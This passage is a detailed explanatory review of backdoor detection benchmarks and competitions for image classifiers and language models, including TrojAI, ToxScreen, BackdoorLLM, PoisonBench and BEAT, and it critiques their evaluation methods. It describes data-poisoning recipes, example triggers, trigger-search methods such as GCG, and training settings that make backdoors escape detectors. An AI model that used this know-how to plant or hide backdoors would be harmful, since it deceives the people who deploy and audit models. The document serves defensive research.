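When tested on models from all three rounds, many detectors from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 did well only on models from their own round. Over time, the team that included Purdue produced detectors that worked on more of the other rounds, but the other leading team's February 2021 detectors did poorly on models from both earlier rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers, so these failures occurred without a change of task.

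NIST warns on the leaderboard that scores apply only to the dataset used and do not measure a detector's general quality. A hidden test set prevents one kind of cheating, but its models may still be very similar to the public ones.

### Which models were harder to judge?

Reese and colleagues studied which properties of a model affect detection by training a decision tree to imitate each of the better detectors, then measuring how much each property influenced the tree's predictions. Well-known architectures and datasets usually made little difference. Training settings, the number of classes and sometimes the kind of trigger mattered more.

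| Round | Harder case | Accuracy in that case | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Trigger changes an object's label | 67% | 89% |
| Names in text, May 2021 | One type of single-word trigger | 47% | 90% |
| Question answering, September 2021 | Trigger is a phrase | 77% | 89% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | Model is a TinyRoBERTa | 74% | 88% |

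In the rows about triggers, "the rest" includes clean models, so part of the gap may arise because detectors are better at recognising clean models than backdoored ones. The published error margins are also too narrow. In the May 2021 round, for example, the analysis treats 16 detectors' classifications of 384 models as about 6,100 independent results, although many of the detectors came from the same team.

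Some findings reversed between rounds. Less accurate object detectors were harder to judge in August 2022, but more accurate ones were harder in February 2023. Chance may explain some of this, because the organisers could test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of settings. In February 2021, for example, they analysed about 300 of the roughly 900 million different models that the settings allowed.

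The rounds offer little evidence about backdoors that often fail to activate, because the organisers left out models that missed their standards for accuracy or attack success. TrojAI's scores therefore apply to backdoors selected for working well. The organisers released many of the excluded models separately. There are 28,235 of these, more than in the official rounds, but NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) warns that they may be poorly trained. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that weaker backdoors lowered their detectors' scores, and a buyer could encounter such backdoors too.

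One TrojAI round, which used a memory game in September 2024, may show the opposite. Detectors correctly classified 85% of the models with a 100% attack success rate and 89% of the others. But each group had 24 models, and about half of TrojAI's models were backdoored, so the two groups may simply be the backdoored models and the clean ones. In that case, the comparison only shows that detectors did worse on backdoored models.

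### Combining detectors

Teams used different methods, so one detector might catch what another missed. For the first 11 rounds, including a trial round, Reese and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to combine the scores from each team's best detector, leaving out poor ones. The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in ten of the 11 rounds. In March 2021, for example, combining detectors reduced cross-entropy from 0.252 to 0.134.

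A buyer would probably see a smaller gain, because the researchers trained the combination on labelled models from the test set and scored it on other models from the same set, while the individual detectors had learned only from the public models. Part of the improvement may also come from better-calibrated probabilities, which lower the cross-entropy without changing how the models are ranked.

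### Natural trojans and doubtful labels

Some triggers arise without an attacker, like the tennis ball in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. Their example is a model that associates cows with grass because the cows in its training pictures usually stand on grass. Someone who discovers this shortcut might exploit it by adding grass to a picture of another animal.

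Natural trojans caused many false alarms, especially in August 2020, when the organisers had not trained the models to resist adversarial examples. The Purdue team built a filter called Ex-Ray to remove such alarms. Suppose a detector finds a patch that makes a classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray then works as follows:

1. It takes clean images of both signs and finds the smallest set of neurons whose activity, if swapped between the two classes, also swaps the classifier's answers. These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the signs.
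2. It does the same for stop signs with and without the patch.
3. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, it treats the patch as natural and drops the alarm.

Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17% to 41%. But an attacker could try to evade Ex-Ray by choosing a trigger that resembles an ordinary feature of the target class.

TrojAI labels a model "backdoored" if the organisers planted a backdoor in it. A detector loses points for flagging a clean model with a strong natural shortcut, even though the shortcut could be just as dangerous to the user. Ex-Ray raises a detector's score by suppressing these warnings. This suits a buyer who wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model, but not one who wants to know whether it is safe to use. A benchmark could serve both by separately recording what the organisers planted and which exploitable shortcuts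 a search can find.

Reese and colleagues left the March 2021 round out of their analysis of model properties because teams had solved it immediately and some of the models labelled clean were in fact poisoned.

### Public data, but few outside entrants

TrojAI published its training models and let outsiders enter the competition, but Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped for more involvement from the research community. To enter, a team had to name a contact person at its institution and package its detector to run unattended. Whenever something went wrong, the team also had to wait for files to pass through Google Drive.

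Using the public models is easier, since a researcher can download a single round and run tests at home. The first round is still 123 gigabytes, which takes nearly three hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Researchers can use the data without entering the competition, so the number of entrants understates the programme's influence.

Old entries are harder to reuse. When Reese and colleagues tried to run earlier detectors on the September 2022 image models, the detectors could not load the models because the organisers had since updated PyTorch, the software used to build them. NIST allows its staff to use the submitted containers when designing later rounds, so the organisers could make new rounds harder for the detectors they already knew.

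### Are older detection methods obsolete for language models?

Reese and colleagues write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They argue that there are too many possible inputs, and that newer triggers can be as subtle as an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. TrojAI's own evidence comes mainly from two detection rounds with very different results.

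In April 2024, two teams achieved a perfect AUROC on the 12 hidden models. The organisers had trained the backdoored models to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed text. A model that had memorised the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", for example, would complete it after "mercury" alone. BAIT exploited the same kind of memorisation in the planted response. It tried each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checked whether the model continued with one particular text unusually often. BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round without adjustment.

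The organisers then made the response less predictable. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the model now answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one related to the question. This removed the fixed text that methods like BAIT mainly rely on recovering. In October 2024, every detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on the 136 hidden models. The cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

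Repairing language models proved difficult too. TrojAI scored repairs by their fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{MMLU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and MMLU is the score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For clean models, the first fraction counts as 1. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 hidden models had backdoors, so a program that changed nothing would score 9/21, or 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time.

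These results support the view that detection for language models is unsolved, but "obsolete" is too strong. The October round had only 11 public training models and came near the end of the programme, so teams had little to work with. As Reese and colleagues describe them, neither round used abstract ideas or conversational context as triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner has since recovered fixed trigger phrases without knowing the planted response in advance, so searching for triggers can still work on some language models.

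## Which benchmarks exist for language models, and how do detectors score on them?

TrojAI's language-model rounds used fixed trigger phrases and only 194 models. Other researchers have built benchmarks with a wider range of triggers and target behaviours, but most of these measure how well attacks work, not how well detectors find them. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what a user could do with a downloaded language model. It tested about 24,000 candidate triggers in each of 28 settings, and the planted trigger ranked first in 14. However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the candidate list themselves.

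### Why language models need different tests

Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for each of an image classifier's labels in turn, because the list of labels is fixed. A language model has no such list, and its backdoor might make it comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, praise a company or write faulty code. A detector must therefore either guess the target behaviour or work without knowing it.

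Triggers vary just as much. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) collects attacks triggered by a single word, several words spread through the prompt, or a topic. ToxScreen adds a writing style, Gen-Z slang. A scanner for fixed phrases, like the one by Bullwinkel and colleagues, could miss this kind of trigger.

Attack success is also harder to measure. A program can check whether a classifier gave the attacker's label, but deciding whether an essay is "strongly negative" takes judgment, and researchers usually leave that to another language model.

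An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Before planting any backdoor, Li and colleagues gave harmful requests to Mistral-7B-Instruct, and it complied with 84% of them. With a BadNets backdoor, it complied with 90% of the requests that contained the trigger, which is the attack success rate, and 58% of those that did not. The attack therefore raised compliance by only 6 percentage points when the trigger was present. Its main effect was to make the model safer when the trigger was absent, because the training data also contained refusals. The same attack had a larger effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied with 21% of harmful requests before the attack and 88% of those with the trigger afterward.

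### Three benchmarks that mainly measure attacks

BackdoorLLM covers eight attacks and six models. According to the *BackdoorLLM* record on Ecosyste.ms, its builders have released poisoned data, training scripts and, since February 2025, backdoored weights for two tasks, jailbreaking and refusal. The weights are LoRA files, which contain a small set of changes to add to a public base model. Researchers who use them therefore already have the difference between the base model and the backdoored one, which model diffing has to work out.

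Li and colleagues added seven defences to BackdoorLLM in May 2025. Hughes and colleagues overlook these when they write that the benchmark evaluates none. None of the seven determines whether a model has a backdoor. LLM-Judge looks for suspicious prompts and did poorly on the refusal task. The other six try to repair the model or control what it writes.

In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, backdoors that made the model refuse requests worked on 84% of triggered prompts. CleanGen, which checks the model's output against a trusted reference model, reduced this to 0.1%. CROW, which retrains the model to process text more consistently, reduced it to 5%.

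On the jailbreaking task, the paper's figures for attack success without a defence average 84%. CleanGen lowered the rate to 42%, but it needs a trusted model that many users lack. Five other defences left it at 83% to 86%, so they had almost no effect. The paper also lists a rate of 96% without a defence, but this seems to be a copying error, because the success rates listed with it for the five attacks are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for a different task, sentiment misclassification.

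*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang et al., 2025) covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models in more than 1,300 experiments, and includes a toolbox for running the attacks. Five of the attacks do not change the model's weights. For example, some put poisoned examples in the prompt or in documents that the model consults. BackdoorLLM also includes such attacks. Scanning a downloaded model cannot detect them because the model itself is clean, so these benchmarks contain fewer attacks suitable for testing model-level detectors than their totals suggest.

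ELBA-Bench also measures the false trigger rate, which is how often an incorrect trigger activates the backdoor. When Llama-2-7B-Chat classified tweets, the rate was 10.5% for a BadNets backdoor and 99% for a backdoor that was supposed to require a combination of words. A test that accepts only the attacker's exact text would reject a trigger someone found even if it activates the backdoor.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, studied preference learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns to favour the answers that people preferred. In one attack, they altered 3% of the data to make models mention a subject such as Tesla when a prompt ended with "What do you think?" They measured success as

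$$\text{attack success}=f_{\text{trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}},$$

where $f_{\text{trigger}}$ is how often the backdoored model mentions the subject when the trigger is present, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ is how often a clean model trained in the same way mentions it. The subtraction removes mentions that would have occurred anyway.

Averaged over four subjects, success ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. The choice of trigger could matter as much as the choice of model. For Llama-3-8B and the subject Tesla, success was 6 points with the trigger "What do you think?" and 97 points with "SUDO".

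Backdoors also responded to triggers that were not in the training data. Fu and colleagues poisoned examples that contained "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" and left those with 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data, it was 28 and 32. An auditor who tried "Current year: 2026" would have found the backdoor without trying either of the attacker's triggers.

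PoisonBench does not test any detectors. Fu and colleagues released their code and said they would release the poisoned data, but a researcher who wants to test a detector must still train the models first.

### Competitions to recover triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models in 2023. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes the task as finding the triggers in a model with a very large number of backdoors. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that each model had 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Teams received the weights, all 100 target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The task had two versions, with models of 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

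The organisers averaged two measures. Recall compares the predicted triggers with the planted ones. If the ten planted triggers for a target text are $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$, and $p$ stands for any of the team's predictions for that text,

$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\max_{p}\,\text{BLEU}(p,t_k),$$

where BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short word sequences two texts share. The other measure, called REASR, uses BLEU to compare the text that the model produces in response to a predicted trigger with the target text.

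Many teams used or adapted existing methods for finding adversarial text. One of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with an arbitrary string and works as follows:

1. It uses gradients to estimate which replacements of a single token would make the target text more likely.
2. It tries a random selection of the most promising replacements.
3. It keeps the best one and repeats the process.

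*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives GCG's best results on this challenge as 0.987 for REASR and 0.167 for recall. GCG's strings could make the model produce almost any target text, but they resembled the planted triggers only slightly more than random guesses did, since random guessing had a recall of 0.14. The top teams' recall was no better, at about 0.16. Maloyan and colleagues use the term "unintended triggers" for strings that produce the target text but aren't the planted triggers.

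CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) limited teams to five entries in the test phase, so they could not improve their final score much by trial and error. But because every model had backdoors, the competition did not test whether a method could recognise a clean model.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference in which teams searched for triggers in five poisoned copies of Llama-2-7B. Each copy had a single trigger that made it comply with any harmful request. Teams received the weights, clean training examples and a clean reward model, which scores how safe an answer is. A team's score was the sum of the five models' average safety scores when its proposed triggers were present, so lower was better. The sum was 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the planted triggers, and the winning team reached −33.4.

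The team in second place recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" Both leading teams compared the five models with each other. Training had changed the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model, more than those of most other tokens. The winning team used this to narrow about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models.

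Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have several matching models with different backdoors. They also poisoned 25% of the data, which probably made the changes easier to see. A month before the deadline, they told teams that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

Another competition that year, described in NeurIPS's *CLAS 2024* (2024), used a model that writes code. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which reuses the task to test AI research agents, teams had to find triggers of up to ten tokens for given pieces of malicious code. For development, teams received a model with five known triggers and 100 example requests. The scoring again combined recall and REASR.

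| Benchmark | What it supplies | What a detection method may use |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorLLM | Poisoned data, code, backdoored LoRA weights for two tasks | Up to the researcher |
| ELBA-Bench | Toolbox for running attacks | Up to the researcher |
| PoisonBench | Code and poisoned data | Up to the researcher |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | Models with 1,000 triggers each | Weights, all target texts, triggers for 20 of them |
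| SaTML competition 2024 | Five backdoored models, data, reward model | Weights, known target behaviour, clean data, reward model, the other four models |
| CLAS 2024 | Backdoored code models | Target code, example requests, five known triggers for development |
| ToxScreen | About 800 backdoored models and evaluation code | Weights and a suspected behaviour |

### How Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen

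ToxScreen is for an auditor who has a model's weights and suspects a particular kind of behaviour, such as loyalty to a certain person. The auditor has no training data or trusted reference model, and doesn't know the trigger or even whether the model has a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues started with six public models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. They planted backdoors with four objectives:

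- **Anti-refusal:** the model complies with harmful requests.
- **Misclassification:** the model labels a harmful message "safe".
- **Sentiment steering:** the model answers in a strongly negative tone.
- **Entity steering:** the model is negative about one person, Elon Musk, whenever he comes up.

For entity steering, the person is the trigger. The other objectives use four kinds of trigger: a single token ("pls"), a phrase ("the year is 2027", with "the year is 2026" in the clean examples), a semantic trigger (expressions such as "POTUS Joe" in training and "Joe Biden" in testing), and a prompt rewritten in Gen-Z slang. Hughes and colleagues insert the trigger words at the start, at the end or at random positions.

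The training data for each backdoor had three parts: poisoned examples, the same kind of prompts without the trigger and with normal answers, and ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, with 10% used for most models. If each of the two clean parts has 500 examples, for instance, a 10% rate requires about 111 poisoned examples and a 1% rate about ten.

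For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control on the two clean parts alone. The control went through nearly the same fine-tuning, so a detector can't succeed just by detecting that a model was fine-tuned, as may have been possible in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. Petrowitsch and colleagues used stricter controls, because their controls' training data also included the trigger.

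### Some of the backdoors do not work

Hughes and colleagues got mixed results with their backdoors, although they describe the attack success rates as high. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, of the strongest backdoor for each objective and model size, with the rate for the same model without the trigger in brackets.

| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
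| Anti-refusal | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Misclassification | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Sentiment steering | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Entity steering | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

In six of the 24 combinations, even the strongest backdoor works 40% of the time or less. Sentiment steering fails almost completely on the 7B and 70B models, and misclassification mostly fails on the 8B model, which is the most susceptible to anti-refusal. Model size does not explain the pattern.

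As with BackdoorBench, a researcher who uses ToxScreen should therefore check each model before counting it as backdoored.

### Trying 24,000 candidates

Token look-up was the simplest method and the most successful. It inserts each candidate into about 150 test prompts, measures how often the suspected behaviour appears, and ranks the candidates by that rate. With about 24,000 candidates, this takes about 3.6 million prompts per setting.

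The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 settings and in the top three in 17. A random ranking would place it in the top three about once in 8,000 tries, so the method clearly detects the effect of the backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the anti-refusal trigger ranked first with a success rate of 97%. That is higher than the 82% in the table above, perhaps because the look-up uses a simpler test for refusals.

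Some of the 14 settings in which the trigger did not rank first may involve backdoors that failed to install, and ranking by attack success could not find those. But in the OLMo-3-7B safety classifier, the planted trigger ranked only 23rd, although misclassification backdoors could reach 100% attack success on that model. Hughes and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

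Gradient-based prompt optimisation recovered no planted triggers. The searches found strings that made the model comply but were unrelated to the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues used GCG to search for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They also tried a version that pushes the model's internal activity away from refusal. The paper mentions three such methods but describes only these two, and it gives no results for individual models.

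The comparison favours look-up, because its candidate list included the right answer, while GCG had to construct one. GCG's failure is still consistent with the results of the 2023 competition, where it also found working strings but not the planted triggers.

### Why jailbreaks cause false alarms

A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's refusals without any planted trigger. Suppose an auditor finds that adding an odd word makes a model explain how to build a bomb. The word may be the attacker's trigger, or the model may have weak refusals that many odd words can bypass. The attack success rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

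In the Llama-3.1-8B anti-refusal model, the median success rate of non-trigger candidates was 53%. In the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also changed the label to "safe", so its rank is not evidence that it was planted. In the Qwen3-4B anti-refusal model, the trigger ranked 345th. An auditor could still shorten the list from 24,000 candidates to a few hundred, but would then have to decide which of them somebody had planted.

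The same problem appeared in the SaTML competition. For one model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no token with it. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) conclude that a detector needs a separate verification step. To test whether a candidate behaves like a real trigger, they reword the prompts without changing the meaning and also alter them in other ways.

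Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model with many jailbreaks is anomalous, so an auditor who finds them has learned something useful even without finding the trigger. This helps in deciding whether to deploy the model, but many jailbreaks are weak evidence of tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 84% of harmful requests in BackdoorLLM's tests before anyone had planted a backdoor in it.

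### Separating triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

Hughes and colleagues also propose a way to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks using the model's weights. The idea is that a trigger bypasses the part of the model that produces refusals, while a jailbreak leaves the model relying on it. The method first measures how strongly the model's internal activity $h$ points in a direction $\hat d$ associated with refusal:

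$$B(\theta,x)=\langle h(\theta,x),\hat d\,\rangle,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in the model's last few layers and $x$ for the input. The gradient of $B$ with respect to $\theta$ shows which weights the refusal signal depends on. The method then measures how much this gradient changes when the input changes slightly:

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\text{the largest singular value of } M.$$

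This is a second derivative, hence the name "curvature". On a request that the model refuses, $\sigma_1$ should be large. If a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, $\sigma_1$ should fall. For a candidate $c$, the method calculates the ratio

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without } c)}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_1$ is 10 for a harmful request on its own. If adding "pls" lowers it to 3, the ratio is 0.3 and "pls" looks like a planted trigger. If another string lowers it only to 9, the ratio is 0.9 and the string is probably a jailbreak, even if it works just as often as "pls". For the steering objectives, the method uses a direction associated with sentiment instead of refusal.

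Hughes and colleagues keep candidates that succeed at least 30% of the time and have a low ratio. They report that this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers, but don't give the numbers. Their plot averages the planted triggers over the types of attack, with one point per model size, so individual triggers that the method would reject could be missed.

The paper also gives two thresholds for the ratio. The description of the method and an appendix use 0.70, while the results and the plot use 0.80. A candidate with a ratio of 0.75 would count as a trigger under one and a jailbreak under the other. Researchers who know the planted trigger can choose a threshold by checking which one keeps it, but an auditor would not know the trigger and could not run that check.

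The measure did give an informative result for semantic triggers. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with the Joe Biden backdoor, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, and their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22. The backdoor had spread to prominent US politicians in general. An auditor who tried any of those names could have found it, so the candidate list does not need to include the attacker's exact words.

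### How realistic is the access?

ToxScreen describes a realistic auditor, but its main test gives the auditor more help than that description allows. Hughes and colleagues drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real auditor wouldn't know the trigger or its position.

For a single-token trigger, the auditor could try the whole vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so this would take about five times as many prompts, and testing each token at both the start and the end would double that. A random sample of 24,000 tokens would have less than a one-in-five chance of including the trigger. Even trying every token can fail, as it did on most of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models.

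A longer trigger, such as "the year is 2027", has too many possible word combinations to try them all. The auditor would need a method that generates plausible phrases, and the look-up test doesn't measure how well any method does this. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner generates phrases from the model's own output, but Hughes and colleagues did not test it.

Other signs of tampering in ToxScreen depend on information the auditor lacks. Installing a backdoor changed some models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to ten percentage points. Anti-refusal backdoors lowered the score, and the two kinds of steering raised it. Hughes and colleagues measured these changes against the matched clean controls, but an auditor with only the suspect model would not know what its score should have been.

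The look-up results also don't include a false positive rate. Hughes and colleagues say the clean controls produced no outliers comparable to the strongest triggers, but they set no rule for deciding, from the ranking alone, whether a new model has a backdoor. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 backdoored settings, which measures trigger recovery and can't be compared with an AUROC from TrojAI. Other researchers could use the released models and controls to test such a rule.

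### An earlier version with a gloomier summary

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, opens in almost the same words as ToxScreen and describes a similar benchmark. It concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but that none reliably finds the backdoors and that searching for them is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead.

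The ICML abstract is probably an earlier version of ToxScreen. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announces a paper for an ICML workshop and lists the same five authors as ToxScreen. ToxScreen puts more emphasis on the success of token look-up, although it also reports that no method reliably finds every backdoor. The difference in tone may come from the look-up results, which the earlier abstract doesn't mention. Since the two papers share authors and probably many models, the ICML abstract is not independent evidence for or against ToxScreen's findings.

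## Do benchmark scores predict success on other backdoors?

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a detector will work on backdoors made in a different way. In one experiment on hate-speech classifiers, a detector caught every backdoored model trained with ordinary settings but none of those trained for longer at a higher learning rate. Both groups had the same task, triggers and poisoning rate.

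### Varying how hard the model trains

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* by varying what they call training intensity, which is how strongly a model learns from the poisoned examples. It depends on the poisoning rate, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data).

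| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | Training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When attack success reaches 70% |
| Moderate (the default) | 3% | 0.00001 | When attack success reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |

The main tests used RoBERTa-Base, a small language model from 2019, on two tasks, recognising hate speech and sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The backdoors worked at every intensity, with average attack success rates of at least 74%, and clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. The missed detections therefore can't be due to backdoors that didn't work.

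Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. DBS searches over mixtures of words and gradually forces the result towards actual words. The third, Meta Classifier, uses the approach that won the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. It classifies a model using summary statistics of the weights in each layer. Yan and colleagues built it from 100 example models, half of them backdoored, with training settings from TrojAI's usual range. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers.

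| Task | Detector | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DBS | 57% | 90% | 43% |
| Hate speech | PICCOLO | 40% | 62% | 53% |
| Hate speech | Meta Classifier | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Film reviews | DBS | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| Film reviews | PICCOLO | 0% | 2% | 31% |
| Film reviews | Meta Classifier | 73% | 50% | 33% |

Conservative training made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector, and so did aggressive training. Some of these differences are small. The moderate and conservative results for individual triggers are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 models per combination. If so, five of the 12 drops under conservative training come from only one or two models. But Meta Classifier fell from 100% to 0% on hate speech with all three triggers, which chance can't explain.

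Conservative training had an uneven effect on Meta Classifier. On film reviews, it raised the share of backdoors caught from 50% to 73%. But when Yan and colleagues built hate-speech classifiers from another model, Electra-Base, with a sentence as the trigger, Meta Classifier caught 35% of backdoors at the default intensity and none after either conservative or aggressive training. On a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, it caught 77% at the default intensity, 17% after conservative training and 7% after aggressive training.

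Benchmark scores can also fail to predict success on other backdoors when the training is ordinary. Yan and colleagues first tested the detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored ones, and the other two detectors caught 69% each. On the researchers' own film-review classifiers, which do the same kind of task, PICCOLO caught only 2% of the backdoored ones at the default intensity. They used its published system unchanged, so its settings may have suited TrojAI's models better, but a user who downloaded PICCOLO because of its TrojAI score would probably leave the settings unchanged too.

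### Why the detectors missed these backdoors

Trigger inversion searches for an input change with a low loss, which means the model confidently predicts the target label. After conservative training, even the real trigger can have a high loss because the model has barely learned the poisoned examples, so the detector won't flag the trigger even if the search finds it. In a case study with a sentence trigger, Yan and colleagues reported a loss of about 5.0 for the real trigger, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. The 5.0 is hard to reconcile with an attack success rate above 70%. When a two-class model predicts the target label, its loss on that input is below 0.7, so the inputs where the attack fails would need an average loss of at least 15.

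Aggressive training teaches the model to react only to the exact trigger. The loss then hardly changes until a detector's search is already very close to the trigger, so the gradient gives the search no direction to follow. A trigger that is a single rare word is still easy to find. On hate speech, DBS caught at least 90% of the backdoors with a word trigger at every training intensity.

Meta Classifier fails because aggressive training moves a model's weights much further than they moved in any of the detector's example models. In the RoBERTa-Base tests, conservative training produced weights close to those from moderate training, so the detector usually still worked. Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained models to the examples. That should fix this failure, but the detector might still fail on other training settings missing from its examples.

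### BEAT on a different type of backdoor

BEAT is a run-time filter for chat models, which Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, designed for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. It needs only text access to the model and works as follows:

1. It chooses a harmful request that the model consistently refuses, called the probe, $p$.
2. It samples several answers to the probe alone.
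3. It adds the user's input $x$ to the probe and samples several more answers.
4. It compares the first few words of the two sets of answers and flags the input if

$$D\big(M(\cdot\mid p),\,M(\cdot\mid p+x)\big) > \epsilon.$$

Here $M(\cdot\mid p)$ is the model's distribution of answers to the probe, $\epsilon$ is the threshold, and $D$ measures how much one set of answers would have to change in meaning to match the other. The model still refuses when an ordinary question is added, so $D$ is small. If the input contains the trigger, the model starts to answer the harmful request and $D$ is large. BEAT's average AUROC was above 99.6% on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and on GPT-3.5-turbo.

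In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built BackdoorLLM, tested BEAT on another type of backdoor. They used an attack called EmbedX to build six text classifiers in which the token "mn", "gogle" or "cf" produces the attacker's label. All three triggers worked every time. BEAT's AUROC ranged from 34% to 93%, and at a 5% false positive rate it caught at most 2% of triggered inputs in any classifier.

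BEAT assumes that a trigger weakens refusals. The EmbedX trigger changes the label given to a film review or news story and isn't intended to affect refusals, so BEAT's probe often has no change to measure. Even the best AUROC, 92.6%, would be of little use in practice, because BEAT caught only 1% of triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate. About five of the 100 clean inputs scored higher than nearly all of the 300 triggered ones.

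This test also violated a second assumption of BEAT, that the model refuses the probe in the first place, because the six classifiers came from small base models without safety training. Li and colleagues also ran BEAT on five small models with a backdoor that does switch off refusals. Its AUROC was 74% on a safety-trained Llama model with three billion parameters and below 50% on the other four. On two models without safety training, it was 4% and 10%, because triggered inputs disturbed the answers to the probe less than clean ones did. The type of backdoor therefore doesn't fully explain BEAT's failure on EmbedX. Researchers could separate the two causes by planting a label-changing backdoor in one of the larger models on which BEAT works well.

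### Recognising the recipe instead of the backdoor

A detector can get a high score by learning how the benchmark's builders trained their models, as may have happened in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. If only the backdoored networks get extra training, a detector that measures how far the weights have moved could have an AUROC of 1 without responding to the backdoor. Randomly splitting the models into training and test sets would not reveal the problem, because both sets would contain the same difference. Outside the benchmark, the detector would flag clean models that had trained for a long time and miss backdoored models that had trained briefly.

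Some published tests don't show whether a detector would work on other backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, report 100% accuracy on LoRA files, also called adapters, for three model families. The backdoored test adapters had the same two triggers, poisoning rates and training recipe as the ones used to build the detector, and differed only in their random seeds. The test also included only 50 clean adapters per family, so even with no false alarms, the true false positive rate could still be about 6%.

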